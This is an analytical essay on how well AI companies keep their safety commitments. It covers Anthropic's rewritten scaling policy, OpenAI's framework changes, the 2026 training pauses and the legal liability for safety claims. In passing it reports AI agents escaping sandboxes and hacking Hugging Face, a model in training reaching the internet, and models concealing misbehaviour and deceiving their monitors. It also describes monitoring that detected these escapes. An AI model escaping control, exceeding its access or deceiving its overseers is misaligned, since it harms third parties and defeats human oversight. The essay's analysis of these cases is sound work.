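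The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, scored 74% on average, while the other ten companies scored 41%. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the July signers already did. If so, a high score doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise them.

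The highest average score, for marking AI-generated content, is also misleading. Fourteen companies got the maximum score, but many of them had nothing to mark because they don't make models that produce sound or images. The average among the eight companies that do make such models was 84%.

### What a zero means

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A company that kept the other seven without telling anyone would score zero on them.

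If 12 of the 16 companies had a programme to detect insider threats, but only 3 of them wrote about it publicly, the study would give those 3 a point and the other 13 a zero. A reader who took each zero as a broken promise would be wrong about 9 of the 13, which had kept it without publicising it.

Companies also have a good reason to say little about how they protect their model weights, because the details could help thieves. Some signatories mostly don't develop models and may have few weights to protect. But at least one company scored the point on each of the three questions about weights, so others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

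Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws. Some of them may have run private programmes by invitation, but discretion is a less plausible explanation for these zeros than for the ones on security, because a reward can only attract people who know about it. The zeros on rewards are therefore closer to evidence of a broken promise.

The scoring could also be generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it partners with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment never defined "protecting children".

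The researchers were stricter about some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for finding software flaws, but hadn't said whether these covered its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies should report what they have done to meet it. They praise Anthropic for publishing a page that matches its promises to its actions, though they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept those promises.

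### The Seoul deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. The deadline makes this promise easier to check than one without a date. The group differed from the White House signatories and included xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept this promise easily, since it mostly confirmed what they had already decided to do. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months.

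xAI is the clearest case of lateness. According to Gallagher, it published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version six months later. If the draft counts, xAI was on time, which shows how little a deadline achieves when nobody has said what the document must contain.

Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Because that figure includes updates, it doesn't show how many of the Seoul signatories were late.

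Independent ratings could give a more current picture than a study whose evidence stops in 2024, if readers know how the raters work and who funds them. Wang and colleagues published the reasons for every score and disclosed that a Stanford fellowship funded one of the four researchers. The evidence for a more recent rating is secondhand. An unsigned web summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, reports that SaferAI, a group that rates companies' safety policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the company rewrote its framework in February 2026. The summary may have matched the scores to the wrong versions of the policy. The figures deserve little weight without SaferAI's own account of its method and funding.

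A rating of a company's safety policy doesn't measure whether the company keeps its promises. A company that promised very little and delivered it would still get a poor rating.

### Broken, rewritten or read narrowly

A company breaks a safety promise when it does something that the promise's wording at the time ruled out. Outsiders who count only breaches will miss cases where a company avoided one by changing the wording first or by deciding that the wording didn't apply.

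Anthropic has admitted to several small breaches in the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised to test its models every three months, but finished one round three days late. Some of its tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic said these lapses posed minimal risk, and responded by extending the testing interval to six months, which made the promise easier to keep. Outsiders might never have learned of the missed date, so the admission is some evidence of honesty.

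Anthropic rewrote another part of the policy in May 2025, the same month it first used a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. The new text no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees who can access the systems that run a model. Anthropic argued that theft by a few employees added little to the danger, because far more people could misuse a model by getting around its safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change just as the requirement was about to apply, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion if the stronger protection had been ready.

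Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks violations of AI companies' safety policies. She describes three cases that fit narrow reading:

- **OpenAI** gave its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a "High" rating for cyber capability, which Gallagher says should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability.
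- **Google** promised new risk tests whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated a mode of Gemini 3 called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that the older model's tests still applied, then added that Google had carried out further tests.
- **xAI** said that its limit on dishonesty didn't cover a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the 50% limit.

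The Google case depends partly on Gallagher's inference that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released a week later. If she is wrong, Google's first answer is more reasonable, though the large jump in performance would still need explaining.

Some narrow readings of a policy are honest, because nobody can foresee every case when writing one. It helps to know whether the company announced its interpretation before needing it. OpenAI and xAI both offered theirs to defend a model they were releasing or had already released. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined OpenAI's wording and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before OpenAI released the model.

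### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The most important rewrite so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic compared each model in training with the models that already needed stricter security. If the new model was at least as capable and the security wasn't ready, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

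Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from the measures it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It still promises to delay in two situations, but only for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation, if Anthropic's safeguards fall short | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
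|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Restrict training or release | Delay, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Restrict training or release | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Restrict training or release, but Anthropic might lower the standard | No promise to delay |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because several companies are close to the frontier and at least one of them may be careless.

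Critics are right that Anthropic abandoned a pledge to pause, but the old pledge was weaker than its reputation. Anthropic's own executives decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and they could approve temporary protections instead of a pause. A footnote also allowed the company to lower its standards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

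#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is that it can't always tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

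It also says that governments have moved slowly and that American politics has turned against regulation. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertain test results are weak evidence that they should.

Anthropic's third reason is that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by setting easy requirements for the higher safety levels, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

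The underlying worry is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

#### The critics' reply

Gallagher replies that companies are predictably weakening promises that get in their way. She quotes a 2024 warning by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Another problem is that every developer can use the competition argument, and if they all do, they end up in the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described.

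Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to pause for long. It acknowledged in February that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. Dropping the promise was more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it later, but outsiders never found out whether Anthropic would have honoured it. They now have less reason to rely on similar promises from Anthropic or anyone else.

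Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gives a better argument for the change. He says the original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous delay. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to the pressure. But a strict rule can make a company's own tests less trustworthy, and an honest report that a model is dangerous may be more useful than a pledge that gives the company a reason to deny it.

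This argument counts as much against letting companies judge their own models as against strict rules. An outside tester with no stake in the release could apply a strict threshold without feeling the same pressure. Anthropic has moved partway towards this by requiring outside review of a risk report when the report covers a sufficiently capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release.

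#### What Anthropic promised instead

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals. It says the goals are not "hard commitments" but that it will openly grade its progress.

So far, the company has mostly kept to this. It published its second risk report on 14 August, less than six months after the new policy took effect. By April, it had met two of its goals, both modest, by launching some ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

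Anthropic has also kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July. In April, it strengthened outside oversight by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, to request external reviews. In July, it reduced internal scrutiny. It had promised in February to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now it promises to share them with at least 200 employees. The company says that it has grown and that some information is too sensitive to circulate widely. This concern is reasonable, but the change means fewer people can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

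### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI also wrote in its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and other changes in the update.

OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

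The last condition may allow a large reduction. Suppose safeguards range from 0 to 100, OpenAI requires 80, and a careless rival releases a dangerous model at 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective than the rival. If every developer had the same clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

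OpenAI's clause is still narrower than Anthropic's new policy in two respects. OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival releases a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic made its change in advance. OpenAI also has to announce any adjustment publicly. Anthropic has a different check, which requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if risks from competitors play a major part in its decision to go ahead.

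A clause that lets a company weaken its requirements matters less if those requirements were already vague. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. The critic added that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about models it would rate "Critical", the most dangerous category.

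### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

OpenAI's pause is the best example of a company acting on a published commitment. OpenAI had said in 2025 that models at the Critical level would need safeguards during development, not just before release. It paused the work on the basis of a preliminary rating, although it could have waited for a final one. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

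Other pauses had mixed causes. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's tighter safeguards to both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible rating. The attack gave OpenAI a strong reason to act, but the framework might have led to some of these measures anyway.

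OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. None of the published commitments described here specifically required the halt.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI later said it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, but didn't attribute the decision to a particular rule.

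Anthropic's pauses also went beyond its written promises. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had recently discovered break-ins by its own models. The delays Amodei announced in November don't clearly fit either situation in which the policy promises a delay.

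| What stopped | What led to it | Did a published promise require it? | Has it resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's work on Astra below the new security standard | Signs of Critical cyber capability | Largely | Partly: OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI's deployment training and largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra | Partly | Yes: the training pause lasted two weeks, and the largest run restarted on 28 August |
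| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | The September breach | Apparently not | Yes, after 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Unclear | Not by 18 November |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins during its tests | Apparently not | The environments paused for several weeks; the evaluations' status is unclear |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | No specific incident, according to Amodei | Apparently not | Planned for January 2027 |
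| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Unclear | No restart announced in November |

#### How much did the pauses cost?

These decisions were more expensive than publishing a policy. Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI's new monitoring, which is mandatory for its most capable runs, adds roughly 20% to the computing a training run needs.

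But a careless company might also pause after a public disaster. Another breach in August could have brought OpenAI more lawsuits and stricter laws, so stopping for two weeks may have been good business. The pauses that followed incidents are therefore weaker evidence of concern for safety than their cost suggests.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model had caused any known harm outside the company. A careless developer might have released it anyway. However, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and another misbehaving model would have been especially embarrassing after the company's incidents that summer.

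OpenAI says the new monitoring works. When it replayed its records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after seeing this attack, so catching it again was a fairly easy test. The September breach is better evidence because it was new, though both accounts come from OpenAI. The system flagged that breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

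OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the basis for its most convincing pause. In August it said its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, many of which date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI says it is tightening its standards, and its spending on monitoring supports that. But, like Anthropic, it is changing its rules as they become burdensome to follow. Outsiders will be able to judge the rewrite by whether a model with Astra's test results would still trigger a pause under the new text.

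Anthropic, by contrast, added a passage to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in April saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its commitments don't cover. Its conduct in August and November fits that statement. But because Anthropic promised only to consider such pauses, it could also have continued without breaking its word.

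## When does a safety claim become a legal liability?

A promise to "strongly consider" pausing gives a court almost nothing to enforce. But when a company says that its test environments are secure, or that it follows its own safety framework, someone may be able to prove it false. American law offers three main ways to do this.

| | SB 53 | State consumer protection law | Securities law on share offerings |
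|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | California's attorney general | State attorneys general, and sometimes consumers | Investors who bought the shares |
| What they must prove | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's own framework | A claim or omission likely to mislead the public | A materially false statement or omission in the offering documents |
| Must they prove intent? | No | Usually not | Not against the company itself |
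| Main defences | The company spoke in good faith and reasonably | The claim was true, too vague to rely on, or unrelated to anything consumers bought | The investor knew the truth, or the shares fell for another reason |
| Money at stake | Up to $1 million per violation | In California, $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Up to the investors' losses on the shares |

### California's rule on misleading statements

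California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety framework.

The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The Act covers statements about risk as well as harm, so a false claim about containment could fall within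 this definition even if nobody had yet been hurt, though a false claim that a chatbot is good for teenagers normally would not.

The rule covers exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance. A company that said its model could help build a biological weapon, knowing it couldn't, would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. People who think developers invent dangers to advertise their models could therefore ask California to investigate. They would need evidence from inside the company or from tests, because an honest warning is legal even if it is frightening.

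A company has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes a sandbox is secure but has ignored several reports of escapes might meet only the first condition.

The good-faith exception protects only statements. The attorney general can also seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework, and good faith is no defence to that. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released a month after the Act took effect, the company said its wording on misalignment safeguards was ambiguous. If that wording was part of its framework under the Act, a court might accept that OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed it had complied. That would excuse OpenAI for claiming compliance, but not for releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

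A false statement by Anthropic about whether it follows its compliance framework would clearly break the rule. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy may not count as a framework under the Act, but a false statement about that policy could still mislead people about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones. Smaller developers may therefore be able to break the ban without paying a penalty.

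The penalty is small even for these companies. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough to cover the maximum penalty for one violation about every eight minutes. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million late in the process, when they also added the good-faith exception.

The Act helps California discover false statements. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. If they black out parts of a published safety document, they must keep the full version for five years. Staff who work on serious safety risks may report dangers or violations to the attorney general, and their employers may not forbid or punish this. The state can therefore sometimes compare a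 company's public claims with what its staff wrote or knew.

No enforcement action under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that companies are complying, because the Act had been in force for less than a year and investigations take time.

### The eight states and ChatGPT

Consumer protection laws are older and broader than AI safety laws. They forbid businesses from deceiving the public about almost anything they sell, so a state doesn't have to show that a catastrophe was possible. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it might have broken such laws.

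Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The state's claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and it is seeking up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The lawyers Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) summarise the main allegation as being that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe, but its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. The states say, for example, that the chatbot reinforces delusions and has coached people to harm themselves. Several also object to how OpenAI marketed it for children under 13, according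 to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). This allegation is closer to the claims developers make in their frameworks and system cards. If OpenAI described particular tests, its internal records should show whether it ran them. If it only called its testing thorough, the states will have to persuade a court that the public would take this to mean something specific.

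OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Its spokesperson also said that "no system is perfect", according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). That caveat could help OpenAI if the company told parents about the remaining dangers when it promoted ChatGPT, but a warning given after the lawsuits can't correct what parents read earlier.

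The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. A later improvement doesn't make an earlier claim true, though it could persuade a judge that new restrictions are less necessary. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is safer. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, has reported that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

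The states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, but some of their other demands have little to do with OpenAI's statements. They want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays Reuters. TheWrap reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing until OpenAI has more safeguards.

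A ruling that OpenAI misled parents about a chatbot wouldn't by itself justify restrictions on research. The states' second claim, that OpenAI is a public nuisance, is a better basis for them because it concerns the company's conduct rather than its statements. But a judge may think that legislators should set any limits on self-improving models. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation.

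### California's case about testing

California's lawsuit of 16 November is more directly about frontier safety claims. The Attorney General of California, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI gave its users and the public four assurances that were misleading:

- It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.
- It used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.
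- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent them from breaking out and causing real damage.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also says, in a passage quoted by the Associated Press, that OpenAI's models concealed their misbehaviour and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them.

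Some of these assurances are easier to disprove than others. The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence against the assurance about sandboxes, if OpenAI claimed that they were strong enough and not just that it was trying to make them strong enough. Records of who was watching the tests could settle whether oversight was constant. "Appropriate safeguards" is much vaguer, and OpenAI could call it an opinion. The exact wording matters a lot, but Bonta mostly paraphrases it in the introduction to his complaint.

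#### The laws he chose

The front page of the complaint lists California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices" (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). To prove that a practice was fraudulent under this law, the state needs to show that it was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone.

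Plaintiffs might still be able to use SB 53. California courts let them sue over violations of other statutes under the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law, and SB 53 leaves the state's other remedies intact. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies resembles a violation of SB 53's rule that developers follow their published frameworks, although an internal policy is not necessarily part of a published framework.

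Bonta had reasons to prefer the older law. Under it, he doesn't have to connect each statement to a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the law has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53. The penalty of $2,500 per violation looks small by comparison, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of 100,000 customers who read a misleading statement, again against both defendants, the total would be $500 million.

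The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money it obtained unfairly. It is seeking court orders that would require OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Those orders might cost OpenAI far more than the penalties, though the company says it has already strengthened its safeguards.

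#### OpenAI's defence

According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI objects that California is singling it out for an industry-wide problem, and points out that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations.

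Other developers' failures don't make OpenAI's assurances true. They would help OpenAI more against the nuisance claim, where it could argue that it had been as careful as anyone knew how to be. OpenAI's later reports show that it was open about the attack, but they can't show that its earlier statements were accurate.

A better defence may be that consumer law doesn't fit the facts. MLex (2026) reported in August that some observers thought these laws were a poor match for internal tests of products that nobody could buy. Hugging Face was also not a customer who had bought ChatGPT because of OpenAI's assurances. California can reply that OpenAI's customers were buying from a company that claimed to develop all its models safely, and might have chosen a competitor if they had known more. That is plausible for a bank worried about security, but less so for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan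 meals.

California uses OpenAI's past warnings about cyberattacks against the company, but OpenAI could also cite them to argue that it didn't hide the danger. This is a limited defence against an accusation of deception, because people can know that a model is dangerous and still believe a false claim that its developer has contained it.

#### What OpenAI left out

California also objects to OpenAI's incomplete disclosure. By the time the state sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told state investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

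This doesn't prove that OpenAI misled anyone, because the figure of 80 counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and many of them may have been minor. SB 53 requires developers to report only a few serious kinds of incident, mostly those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. But OpenAI would be misleading people if it presented the 27 as a full account. Its claim to have made an "extensive and transparent effort" gives people reason to ask what it chose to leave out.

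The breach of 20 September shows how an accurate statement can give the wrong impression. OpenAI said its monitoring had caught the breach within minutes. California adds that the training run didn't stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Both accounts can be true, but someone who heard only the first would probably think OpenAI had stopped the run almost at once.

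### A prospectus that warns of extinction

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and made a later version public on 26 October. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if its documents contain a materially false statement or leave out a material fact that the rules require. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but they have a defence if they investigated carefully and had good reason to believe the documents were accurate.

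The possible damages are much larger than any penalty under SB 53. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its offering. If a misleading statement caused the shares to fall 10% below the offering price, and the original buyers still held all their shares, they could claim about $8.1 billion. They could not claim for any part of the fall that had another cause.

The risk factors section partly protects the company from such claims by listing what could go wrong. An investor who has read that models might cause a catastrophe will find it hard to argue that the company hid the possibility. American courts have also dismissed claims about optimistic predictions that came with specific and adequate warnings. Lawyers therefore have reason to list many risks. Anthropic's risk factors fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan.

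A warning protects a company much less if what it warns of has already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had described misuse of its users' data as something that might happen when it already had. Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". By then, its models had already broken into other organisations' systems. A prospectus that described such events only as a possibility could mislead investors. But Anthropic had announced the break-ins in July, so few investors could credibly say they didn't know about them.

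#### How the wording changed

Before the offering, people at Anthropic had described the danger of AI much more bluntly. Dario Amodei had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning. The State of AI pointed out that Anthropic would soon have to describe the same risks in a document that its officers and directors signed.

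| Subject | Earlier public statements | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern shared by some "within our organization" |
| Safeguards | Hubinger: Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence | Models have become better at evading some safety techniques, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" |
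| Political backlash | Anthropic accused the government of punishing it for its views | The Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and customers may demand extra contractual protections |

The prospectus is milder about extinction. The passages Nolan quotes give no probability, and "could" commits Anthropic to very little. The prospectus is quite frank about safeguards. It does not help a developer win customers to tell them that its models can conceal their objectives, or that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The discussion of the Pentagon is also less flattering to Anthropic than the company's public position, because Anthropic acknowledges there that it could lose business even if it wins in court.

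Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He says its prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. He thinks Anthropic is trying to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Companies rarely publish probabilities for the risk factors in their prospectuses, and Mowshowitz himself calls much of Anthropic's prospectus pro forma. Nobody could verify a figure of 10% or 25% for extinction. Anthropic would also have had to defend the basis for any number it published, whereas Amodei could offer one in an interview as a personal guess.

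Investors may not need an estimate of the probability of extinction either. Mowshowitz jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so the estimate wouldn't help an investor choose between them. Securities law is meant to inform investors, not to warn the public. Smaller disasters matter more for investor disclosures because shareholders would still be alive to bear the cost of the lawsuits.

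Convention explains the missing probabilities well, but it explains the mild treatment of alignment less well. Prospectuses often admit unpleasant facts directly, such as a history of losses or weak accounting controls. If Anthropic's managers agreed with Hubinger, the company could have written just as directly that it had no plan to align superintelligence. It may have come close, since the *Wall Street Journal*, which Mowshowitz quotes, found that the risk factors included uncertainty over how Anthropic would prevent its models from causing harm.

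#### What investors learned about Anthropic's plans

Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. On his reading, Anthropic told investors it would adopt embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was voluntarily delaying a training run and pausing releases.

Those delays support Mowshowitz's view, and liability may help explain why Anthropic's actions differed from its prospectus. Investors could sue over a promise to slow down if the company had no real intention of keeping it, so it was safer to promise little and do more. Someone who judged Anthropic by its prospectus alone would have underestimated its caution in November.

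He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have its models help build better ones, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Amodei has asked for a law limiting this same practice. He can sincerely want a limit that binds everyone while warning investors that Anthropic would suffer if it stopped alone. But someone who has read only his essays might not realise how much of Anthropic's business depends on where legislators set the limit.

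#### After the listing

The October version of the prospectus had no share price, which Anthropic was to add in an amendment. Investors were trading the shares by late November. Any lawsuit about the prospectus would depend on the final version, whose wording may differ.

Amodei's essays can now create liability. Once a company's shares are trading, investors can sue over public statements outside the prospectus, including blog posts and interviews. They have to prove more than they would for a prospectus, usually that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Federal law also protects many predictions that come with meaningful warnings. This protection doesn't apply to statements made in a company's first public offering, although the courts' own rule can. The warnings in Anthropic's risk factors may therefore help it defend what Amodei says later.

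Opinions are harder to challenge than statements of fact. The Supreme Court held in 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. When Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely, an investor suing over that statement would have to show that he didn't believe it, or that he left out something that made his belief much less reasonable than it sounded.

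### Does liability make claims truer or scarcer?

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the law would encourage companies to avoid false statements by saying nothing instead of checking their facts. Even an honest company might stop talking about catastrophic risk if it thought a court could later find its statements misleading.

*Greenwash* (2011), a theoretical paper by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, models a similar problem in environmental disclosure. A company may know that one of its activities went well and another went badly. It can publish both results, only the good one, or neither. If it publishes only the good one, activists may discover the other and punish the company for misleading people. Lyon and Maxwell found that under some conditions this threat makes companies disclose less.

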